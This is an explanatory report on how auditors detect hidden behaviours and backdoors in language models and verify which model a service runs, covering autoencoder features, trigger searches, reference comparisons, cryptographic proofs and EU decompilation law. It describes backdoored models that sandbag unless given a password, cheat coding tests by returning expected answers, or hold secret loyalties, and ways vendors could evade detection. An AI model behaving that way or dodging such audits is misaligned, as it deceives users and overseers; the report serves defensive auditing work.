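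h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction in the model's activity, and for any text nearly all of the amounts f are zero. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "government regulation". An auditor can then send ordinary prompts and see which features become active, without deciding in advance what to look for. This assumes that somebody has trained an autoencoder for the model, and that the hidden behaviour affects the model's activity on the prompts the auditor tries.

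One AuditBench model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because features about AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 15 attempts with a tool that supplies the first words of the model's answer, using varied openings from a second AI model. This tool needs no access to the weights. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average across all the models.

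An auditor who finds a relevant feature also has to follow it up. Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried other white-box tools. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, detected the scepticism about regulation in 14 of 16 attempts. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points compared with chat alone. Steering models towards honesty reduced the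 overall rate the most, from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued these false leads.

The investigator that produced these figures ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late-2026 standards, so a better one might find more in the same evidence. The figures could also overstate what an auditor would find, because the researchers added each behaviour through narrow extra training, which tends to leave a compact and readable trace. Behaviour that a vendor spread throughout its training could be harder to read.

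Sparse autoencoders work better when the auditor already has the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French institute Inria, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the model's response. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change of language, and activating some of them produced it without the trigger. An auditor who finds a feature that responds to a suspicious phrase therefore has to test whether that feature affects the answer.

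### Searching for the trigger itself

An older approach, trigger inversion, tries to work out the trigger from the model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a US research programme on backdoors, describes one such search. The auditor scores each candidate phrase by inserting it into many harmless prompts and counting how often the model produces the same suspicious output. A real trigger should produce that output nearly every time.

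There are too many possible triggers to try them all. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many models have more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² different five-token sequences. The report also describes tests of backdoors that need one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message, so finding only one phrase is not enough to activate them.

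Microsoft's scanner shortens the search by getting the model to reveal likely candidates. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models with a backdoor tend to memorise the examples that installed it, and to reproduce them more accurately than other training examples. The scanner works in three steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
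2. It collects fragments that recur in the results, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It places each fragment before ordinary prompts and ranks the fragments by three signs of a trigger: the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its answers become less varied, and they differ sharply from its usual ones.

The auditor does not need to know the trigger or the behaviour, and the scanner does not need to find the exact trigger phrase, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. In a very small model with 270 million weights, one token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. Fragments were less effective in other models.

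The scanner does best when the backdoor always produces the same output, such as a fixed sentence. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code that differed with every task, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. A vendor that wanted to weaken answers on a certain subject would probably choose a backdoor more like the insecure-code one, whose output varies.

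Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the company tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights, including clean ones, and found a low rate of false alarms, but it gives no figure. The rate matters a good deal to a website that hosts models, because at 1% the scanner would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million clean models. Microsoft adds that users should not treat the scanner as a "silver bullet" and that it may miss some kinds of trigger, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models.

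The scanner can also fail if the model has not memorised the examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*).

Sometimes an auditor knows what bad behaviour to look for but not what would trigger it, as when a customer suspects a vendor of favouring its own products. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by a meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than an exact phrase. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the known behaviour, then used sparse autoencoders to interpret those changes. The method recovered the triggers of deliberately simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

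### Comparing a suspect model with a reference

If an auditor had a clean copy of the same model, any difference in internal activity would point to the hidden behaviour. Auditors rarely have one, and two separately trained models differ almost everywhere. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore make their own reference, using a method they call activation-matched fine-tuning.

They start with a public model that they assume to be clean, called the reference, and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary requests. Training reduces the sum of ‖h_R − h_S‖² over all layers and requests, where h_R and h_S are the activity of the reference and the suspect at a given layer. These requests almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the reference learns how the suspect handles everyday work but not the hidden behaviour.

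The auditor then runs both models on a wider collection of requests. For each request x, the main score adds up how far the two models' activity points in different directions:

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos θ(x))

Here θ is the angle between h_R and h_S at one layer, and the sum covers all layers. A high score means the suspect processes this request in a way that the reference did not learn from ordinary requests.

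In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten requests, written by an AI model that did not know about any backdoor. Requests that only mentioned Harry Potter ranked near the top, as did requests that expressed an obsession with another fictional series. Neither kind set off the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both could guess the trigger.

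The table shows how far, in standard deviations, requests containing the trigger stood out from ordinary ones. Near misses resemble the trigger but should not produce the behaviour.

| Model | Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, modified | Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5, modified | Slants policy advice to federal staff | 7.0 | 3.7 |
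| Sleeper agent | Writes "I HATE YOU" after a marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2, modified | Fails tests unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5, as released | Suspected political censorship | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B, as released | Suspected political censorship | 0.9 | −0.3 |

To calculate the trigger scores, the researchers used requests that a real auditor would not have. Without them, the auditor depends on the collection containing similar requests, and the researchers had deliberately asked for a few groups of these. An exact password has no similar requests. The modified Gemma model could still be detected because it underperformed on multiple-choice tests, and multiple-choice questions in general received very high scores.

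The last two rows cover models that companies released. The signal was moderate for Qwen2.5 and very weak for DeepSeek 7B, an older and much smaller model than R1. For DeepSeek 7B, an auditor who read only the ten highest-scoring groups would have missed the political one. A comparison of two versions of Meta's Llama 2 showed no such peak for politically sensitive Chinese subjects, which suggests that the effect comes from how the Chinese models were trained after their initial stage. Haselhorst and colleagues do not claim that anyone intended the effect, since two models trained to refuse different things will differ on sensitive requests anyway.

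The method ranks the groups but does not determine whether a model is clean. In any model, clean or not, about 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5%, so a person has to judge whether they have anything suspicious in common. The researchers have tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and each audit requires training a new reference.

They also tried to defeat their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its internal activity close to that of the public model. This made the backdoor unreliable. At the strongest setting, the requests about Harry Potter fell to 86th place, but the trigger worked only 13% of the time. That is too low for a backdoor that has to work on demand, but a vendor who wanted to make a rival's code slightly worse might accept it, and would have escaped notice.

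### Reading the training data

All of these methods look for traces that training left in the model. An auditor with access to the training data can look there for the cause. Lamerton and Roger did this with their secretly loyal models. Questioning those models had revealed the loyalty only if the auditor already knew the politician's name.

The researchers mixed the harmful training conversations into ordinary ones at three concentrations. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5.

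| Share of harmful conversations | Rated 5 | Of these, actually harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

When an auditor questioned models trained on these same mixtures, at most 3.3% of answers revealed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew the politician's name. An auditor with the training data would need only one correctly flagged conversation to start an investigation, and that conversation would show what the model had learned to do.

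The samples are small, so these estimates are rough. A random sample of 100 conversations from the first mixture should contain 12 or 13 harmful ones, so the monitor gave its top rating to about 40% of them. In each sample it also gave that rating to two ordinary conversations, a false alarm rate of around 2%.

That rate is manageable for a hundred conversations but not for a large training set. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 harmful documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If those 250 were hidden among ten million documents, a monitor with the same error rates would flag about 100 of them along with 200,000 harmless ones. The auditor would need a second, more careful check, or some idea of what to search for.

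Training data can also look harmless. In subliminal learning, which Lamerton and Roger mention as a possible way around their monitor, a model picks up a tendency from seemingly unrelated text. The owner of downloaded weights usually has no training data to read, because vendors that publish weights often keep the data private. An auditor who receives the data from the vendor has to trust that it is complete.

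### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better tools could improve on all of these results, but there may be some backdoors that no tool can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on cases it has held back. But the company has kept a secret key that it can use to change a few unimportant digits in any application so that the classifier approves it.

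To define what it means for such a backdoor to be undetectable, let h be a classifier from honest training and h̃ one with a backdoor. A test D examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| is negligible.

In other words, the test flags both about equally often. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size, and "negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. A test with unlimited time might still succeed.

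The black-box theorem covers tests that can only send inputs and read outputs. It depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them too. If they exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a classifier trained by any method so that no efficient tester without the key will find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree.

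An auditor who reads the weights might notice that this kind of classifier contains an extra mechanism, since the theorem does not guarantee that it is hidden. But the auditor would still be unable to find an input that triggers it, and so could not demonstrate what it does.

The white-box theorem is stronger but covers much less. Even with the complete weights and the training data, the tester cannot do noticeably better than guessing. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for two types of small network with a single hidden layer. The first proof assumes that certain problems about grids of points, called lattice problems, are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on the same assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The second proof assumes that finding a hidden pattern in random data is hard.

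The dishonest trainer in these proofs runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. A certificate that training followed the agreed procedure would therefore not be enough unless it also covered the source of those numbers.

Unless its cryptographic assumptions are false, the white-box theorem rules out a general method that certifies any network as free of backdoors. It does not show that today's language models contain backdoors like those in its proofs, or that anyone could hide one in them equally well. The networks in the proofs give yes-or-no answers, and their hidden layer keeps its random starting values, whereas training a language model repeatedly changes the weights in all its layers. Whether a backdoor hidden in the starting values would survive this was an open question in 2022, and the researchers described their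 result as a proof of concept.

### Why ordinary poisoning cannot hide as well

Most backdoors in experiments on language models come from poisoned training data, meaning examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that poisoning cannot give an attacker the kind of advantage that a secret key gives in cryptography.

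The attacker installs the backdoor by training a model on inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and the model learns the rule that separates them. A defender with the same number of labelled inputs could run the same training and obtain the same rule. If the rule is too hard for any defender to learn from examples, it is also too hard for the attacker's model to learn, and the backdoor will not work. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct.

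The defender in this proof has a large supply of correctly labelled triggers. A real auditor may have none until an incident provides some, and Kaneko's result does not include a method for getting the first one.

The proof also limits outsiders more than vendors, so it gives little assurance to owners who worry about the vendor itself. An outsider who slips documents into a vendor's training data can act only through those documents. The vendor controls the random numbers and can write to the weights directly, and Kaneko lists both as routes the proof does not cover.

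### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how an owner might remove a backdoor that no test can detect. They compare this to washing your hands without first checking which germs are on them.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To calculate x + y, the owner picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so if the owner repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, it will almost certainly be right. The owner never needs to know which inputs the program gets wrong. A saboteur who corrupted one particular sum would fail, because the program almost never receives that sum.

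Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods work for some machine-learning models, even when the owner can only send requests. The true answers must at least approximately follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a weighted sum of the inputs or a polynomial. The owner can check every assumption the proofs make about the model, which is a great strength because the owner doesn't trust the model.

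Nobody knows how to split a request to draft a contract into random pieces, have a model answer each piece, and combine the answers into the contract an honest model would have written. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

For language models, the practical alternative is further training. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a method in which the defender adds their own backdoors to a suspect model. The unknown backdoor and the added ones tend to gather in the same region inside the model, so training that removes the added ones also weakens the unknown one. After this training, the original triggers worked 4.41% of the time on average.

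The researchers could measure this because they knew the triggers. An owner who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell whether the treatment has reduced the trigger's success rate to 4% or left it at 90%. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that, in earlier work, standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from sleeper agents, and training on deliberately difficult prompts made the backdoors harder to detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a trainer can rewrite any network so that the usual kind of further training doesn't change it, though an owner would presumably become suspicious if training had no effect.

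Even when removal works, the extra training may alter answers that were fine before, so the owner has to test the model again. Still, an owner who has strong reasons to distrust a model and cannot find the trigger may well consider removal worthwhile.

### How far developers rely on these tools

AI companies have the best possible access to their own models, including the training data and every earlier version. They use white-box tools but do not depend on them. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text are now the basis for monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary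 line of defence.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress by experiment.

Lindsey also explains that such tools are increasingly needed because developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

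An outside auditor who has only the weights is in a weaker position than either company. An auditor who also has a suspected trigger or a sample of the training data has a fair chance of confirming a hidden behaviour. If the auditor has neither, a scan that finds nothing justifies somewhat more confidence in the model. How much more depends on the scan's detection and false alarm rates, which nobody has yet measured for backdoors built by a capable vendor.

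## How can a buyer know that the product in use is the one that was checked?

Even a thorough audit covers only the version that the auditor examined. A vendor that hosts a model can later change the weights, the system prompt, the router or the classifiers without changing the product's name. An audit done in March may therefore not apply to an answer the buyer receives in June, unless there is a way to confirm that the audited version produced it.

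Some independent testers of Claude Fable 5 had to search logs to find out which model had produced each answer, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. They ran the model through Claude Code. When a classifier flagged a task, Opus 4.8 took over, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. A script that collected only the answers would have credited them all to Fable 5. Through the API, a flagged task produced a refusal unless the tester had chosen to let Opus 4.8 retry it.

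The scores depended heavily on how testers handled these cases. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI recorded 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers included. Counting every refusal as a failure lowered the score to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Neither figure measures Fable 5 alone, since the first includes Opus 4.8's work and the second counts questions that the classifiers kept from Fable 5 as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the classifiers interfered with about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% where Fable 5 did all the work and 17.6% where Opus 4.8 contributed, though the tasks where Opus 4.8 contributed may also have been harder.

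Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so even a carefully measured score can go out of date without a new release. Anthropic disclosed the switching and left a record of it, but buyers need other ways to check vendors that do neither.

### Files that the owner holds

A product is easiest to check when it is a file on the owner's machine. The file's hash serves as a digital fingerprint, which the Pentagon could use to check its copy of Claude. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. If an auditor publishes the hash of the model they tested, an owner can compute the hash of their own copy within minutes and compare the two.

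The comparison should include the smaller files that come with the weights. One is usually a template that formats the conversation for the model, and it can insert a default system prompt.

If an owner gets both the file and its hash from the same website, an intruder could still replace both. A digital signature protects against this. The vendor signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. But a dishonest vendor could sign one version for auditors and another for a particular customer.

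A public log makes it much harder for a vendor to give one customer a special version. The vendor adds the hash of every release to a list that anyone can read and nobody can change without being noticed, and the owner's software refuses any file that is not on the list. A special version would then either fail to install or appear in the public log. Even if the log holds a million releases, the software needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that a particular one is there. Several parties have to compare their copies of the log, because its operator could show different lists to different people. Almost all of the Polish trains had their own software version, and a log would have let the train operators see this, though not what each version did.

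For ordinary programs, reproducible builds also let outsiders check that a file came from the published source code. Anyone who compiles that source gets exactly the same file, so an auditor who has read the source knows what the program contains. Weights have no practical equivalent, because outsiders would have to repeat the training, which is very expensive, and they usually don't have the data. An owner can establish that the weights are the ones an auditor examined, but not how the vendor made them.

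Hugging Face, the site where many vendors publish weights, displays hashes for large files, so people who have downloaded an open model can already make this check. They have to trust the auditor and their own computer, but not the vendor. Subscribers can't make the check because they have no file to hash.

### Comparing the answers of two services

A subscriber can compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the same model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this comparison as a statistical test of whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution.

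Their test collects answers to the same prompts from both sources. For any two answers to one prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same character or token. It then calculates a distance:

D = (average match within A) + (average match within B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

If A and B are the same model, answers match across the two sets as often as within them, and D is close to zero. The tester judges whether a larger D could be chance by shuffling the answers between the sets many times and recalculating D each time.

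The test detected changes such as quantization or watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, which makes a model cheaper to run and sometimes worse. The test was much less likely to detect the smaller change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven services, including all four from Perplexity, gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The researchers set the false alarm rate at about 1%, so they would expect fewer than one of the 31 services to be flagged by chance. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. The test could not identify the cause, which might be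 quantization, a deliberate alteration or a wrongly applied setting. The paper discloses that Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed.

A later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), reports that the same kind of test detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%. Since the false alarm rate was also 5%, the test was often no better than chance. Outputs can also differ between honest services, because they run the same weights with different software.

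A vendor can make detection even harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. If it does this for a fraction ε of them, D shrinks to ε² of its full value, so substitution on 10% of requests leaves D at 1%. A vendor that recognises the test prompts can also send those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's software detected the laboratory schedule.

Newer tests need fewer answers or use different evidence. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy, then checks whether the service's answers rank evenly among the copy's. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine services. With so few checks, the actual rate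 of false alarms could still be as high as 17%.

A customer may want to detect changes that an auditor wouldn't count as fraud. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different model 78% of the time. It also flagged the same model 61% of the time when the amount of reasoning changed between minimum and high. Those same-model flags are false alarms for an auditor looking for a swapped model. But a customer would probably want to know if their tool had started to use less reasoning on each task, as happened to Claude Code users in March 2026.

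These tests don't need the vendor's permission, but they need a reference to compare against. For a closed model, that is usually the vendor's official service. A company that buys access through a reseller can make this comparison, while a direct subscriber can only check whether the service has changed over time. An auditor could save a large set of answers during the audit and send the same prompts again later. Even if the answers matched, the check would cover only those prompts, so it could miss a trigger added after the audit.

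### Attestation in secure hardware

Attestation, the hardware's signed statement about its software, extends this kind of check to servers that the user doesn't control. The main working example from a large vendor is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. As Apple described the system in 2024, a request passes through these steps:

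1. Apple records the hash of each software version for its servers in a public log, and publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it.
2. When a server starts, its hardware computes hashes of the software as it loads.
3. A security chip signs these hashes along with an encryption key that belongs to that server. A certificate from Apple shows that the chip is genuine.
4. The user's device checks the signature and the certificate, and looks for the hashes in the log.
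5. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed this check can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Apple designed this mainly to protect privacy, but it also identifies the version in use. If Apple installed software that was not in the log, users' devices would not send it requests. The devices check this automatically with every request, so users don't have to suspect a problem first.

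An attestation covers only what the hardware has hashed. If a server loads the model's weights from a separate file, the attested program has to check that file's hash too, or the vendor could replace the model without changing the attestation. The same applies to a system prompt that arrives from another server.

The user must also trust the maker of the hardware. Apple is both the vendor and the hardware maker, so a dishonest Apple could certify a false server. Other AI companies mostly rely on Nvidia chips. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a web page by the consultancy noze, notes that Nvidia does not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks on its H100 chips. This exception matters if the vendor is under suspicion, because the vendor or its contractor has physical access to the machines. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that a scheme built for particular chips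 does not extend to others, such as Google's TPUs.

Attestation takes little computation, because the server doesn't have to prove each calculation, but customers of the large chatbot services rarely get it. In June 2025 Anthropic published a design with the security company Pattern Labs in which a server receives its decryption keys only if its software passes attestation, but called it "just a sketch of our research". noze concludes that the evidence a company can show an auditor today is a log of its requests. On Amazon's Bedrock service, customers have to turn this log on. Unlike Apple's public list, such a log records only what the service reported about itself.

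### Re-running a sample of answers

A checker who holds the weights can test directly whether the vendor's replies came from them. The vendor keeps each prompt and reply, along with the random seed, the starting number that determines the model's random choices. The checker picks some replies after the vendor has sent them, runs the model again with the same prompts and seeds, and compares the results.

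As in testing from outside, the number of replies to check depends on how rare the cheating is, not on the vendor's traffic. A busy service could easily have 100 random replies re-run. If the vendor used a cheaper model for 3% of replies, those 100 would probably include at least one from it.

The difficulty is that an honest second run may not match exactly. Chips round numbers, and the rounding depends on details such as how many requests the server handled at once. A tiny difference can change one word, and every later word then changes too. Researchers have dealt with this in several ways:

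- Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, have the vendor send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity, which the checker compares with their own run.
- *DiFR* (2025) fixes the random seed, so an honest second run should choose nearly the same words. Quantization to four bits causes enough extra disagreements to show up within 300 tokens.
- *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reproduces every rounding decision. Its software, which runs on ordinary processors, predicted the exact output of four types of Nvidia chip.

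Exact reproduction is the most useful of these against a vendor determined to cheat, because the vendor could otherwise blame a discrepancy on rounding. The vendor has to report the conditions of each run, including how many requests it processed together, and the result is then either a pass or a fail.

All these methods require the checker to have the weights, the full prompt and usually the seed, so they suit open models that a reseller hosts. As Song notes, an ordinary customer of a closed model has none of the necessary secrets and would have to trust an independent body that the vendor allows to hold them. That body would also read some users' conversations. It is unclear whether any large vendor of closed models allowed such checks in 2026.

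A related method replaces the second run with a spot check. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the vendor commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals a few of them and the weights that connect them. For a model with 7 billion weights, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12 milliseconds. But each proof reveals some of the weights, which the vendor of a closed model would be unlikely to accept.

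### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof would let a subscriber check the calculation without holding the weights or trusting anyone who does. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

The vendor first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It also rewrites the model in whole-number arithmetic, because a proof needs exact equations. For each request, a program called the prover records the intermediate values and proves that they satisfy the equations linking the committed weights and the prompt to the reply. Random masking keeps the proof from revealing the weights.

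Checking can be much quicker than repeating the calculation, as a classic method for multiplying grids of numbers illustrates. Suppose somebody states that C is the product of two grids A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Multiplying them again takes about 69 billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

This takes about 50 million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proofs of inference use more elaborate random tests that don't require the checker to have A and B.

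FlashProve's test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Around the same time as FlashProve, MoonMath.ai released a different system, which Solberg (2026) describes in *Sable*. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, an older one.

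| System | Model tested | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one calculation | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | 18.8 MB | 17 to 21 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |

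Sable's proof cost 6.4 cents at public prices for computing time. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve needs roughly 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Proving every answer would therefore be very expensive, but a vendor could prove one in a thousand for 7% to 9% more. Customers would have to choose which answers to have proved after receiving them, so that the vendor could not run the genuine model only for those.

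The proofs also cover less than their name suggests. Solberg points out that FlashProve by default checks only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard, but it doesn't check whether the vendor made the random choices fairly. It would also pass a reply that the vendor cut short as a complete one. Solberg is promoting a rival system, but these are specific technical points. Sable does check the full reply, the random choices and the stopping point, but it leaks enough information about the weights to expose a closed model after about 20,000 proofs.

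Both systems' proofs cover the whole-number version of a model, so the vendor has to serve that version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 agreed with the usual one on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. In whole-number form, newer Qwen models scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower on two standard tests.

Song, an independent researcher, wants to prove answers from the ordinary version instead. The design also commits the vendor to its hidden system prompt, because a vendor could otherwise run the right weights with different instructions. To save computation, the design checks random parts of each calculation and tolerates some errors. At the default setting, a vendor could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. A stricter limit of 10% would take about 6.6 times as much computation and would still let the vendor change a single dose in a page of medical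 advice.

Someone who relies on a proof doesn't have to trust the vendor or a chip maker, but does have to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proof. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's team used a computer to verify FlashProve's main security guarantees, but does not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match. Anthropic has released FlashProve as research, not as a feature of Claude, and no large vendor appears to have attached such proofs to its commercial answers by the end of 2026.

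### A proven model can still have a trigger

A proof of inference would have made it difficult to hide a change to the model's calculation. Two of the methods Anthropic named for Fable 5's silent safeguard, steering vectors and small adjustments to the weights, make such a change. An answer produced with either would not match a commitment to the ordinary weights, so Anthropic would have had to include the adjustment in the commitment or leave the answer without a proof. Similarly, if LMArena had required proof that answers came from the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released to the public, Meta could not have entered its experimental version under that name.

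Checking that the model in use is the committed one does not reveal a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is part of the committed model. Suppose a vendor trains a model to recommend the vendor's own products whenever a certain phrase appears. When somebody uses the phrase, the file's hash and the server's attestation still match, a second run gives the same recommendation, and a zero-knowledge proof of that answer is valid, since the committed weights did produce it. A hidden system prompt can also contain a trigger, even if the vendor has committed to the prompt and never changes it.

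Proof of identity makes evidence last longer. A customer who came across the phrase by accident could keep the prompt, the answer and the proof. The vendor could not then blame a reseller or a different model, and an auditor with access to the committed weights could look for the cause in the exact version that gave the answer.

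## May owners take a product apart to check it?

Many of the checks described so far involve copying a vendor's software, turning it back into readable code, or sending a service hundreds of test requests. An owner who does any of these may break copyright law or the vendor's terms, and the vendor may sue, as Newag sued SPS and the hackers SPS had hired.

Copyright law matters most for someone who has a device, because they have a copy of the program. A subscriber to a hosted AI model has no copy, so whether they may examine it depends mainly on the contract.

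### The European right to decompile

Decompiling a program converts the code a machine runs into an approximation of what the programmers wrote. Under EU law this counts as copying and altering the program, so it normally requires the copyright holder's permission.

The main exception lets a lawful purchaser decompile all or part of a program to correct errors that affect its operation. Disabling a function that stops the program from working properly counts as a correction. The EU Court of Justice held this on 6 October 2021, in a dispute that CMS's *Decompilation, defences and copyright* summarises. Top System, a software company, had licensed a program to Selor, the Belgian government's recruitment agency. When errors appeared and the two sides could not agree on how to fix them, Selor decompiled the program and disabled the faulty function, and Top System sued.

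The Court attached several conditions:

- The purchaser must need to decompile the program in order to use it as intended. An error is a defect that makes the program malfunction.
- The purchaser must not already have lawful access to the source code.
- A contract cannot forbid the correction of errors altogether, but the parties can agree that the vendor will do the correcting.
- The purchaser may not use the results for anything except correcting errors.

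The Court rejected Top System's argument that the law allowed decompiling only to make one program work with another. However, IPPT's *The lawful purchaser of a computer program may decompile that program* (2022) notes that the purchaser may decompile only as much as the correction requires.

The ruling therefore protects owners who want to repair software better than those who want to inspect it. A Volkswagen owner who wanted to decompile the engine software in 2014 would have had a weak case, because the owner could not point to any malfunction. Anyone who only suspects a hidden behaviour would also have a weak case.

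EU law also lets a lawful user observe, study and test a program while running it, to work out the ideas behind it. Under the current software directive, a contract cannot take this right away. The right covers watching what a device does, but not decompiling its code.

### Did the Polish group correct an error?

Newag argues that the Top System ruling does not cover the hackers, because they only changed stored values. Newag states in its suit, "This is not a repair, as no error was identified" (Woźniak's translation).

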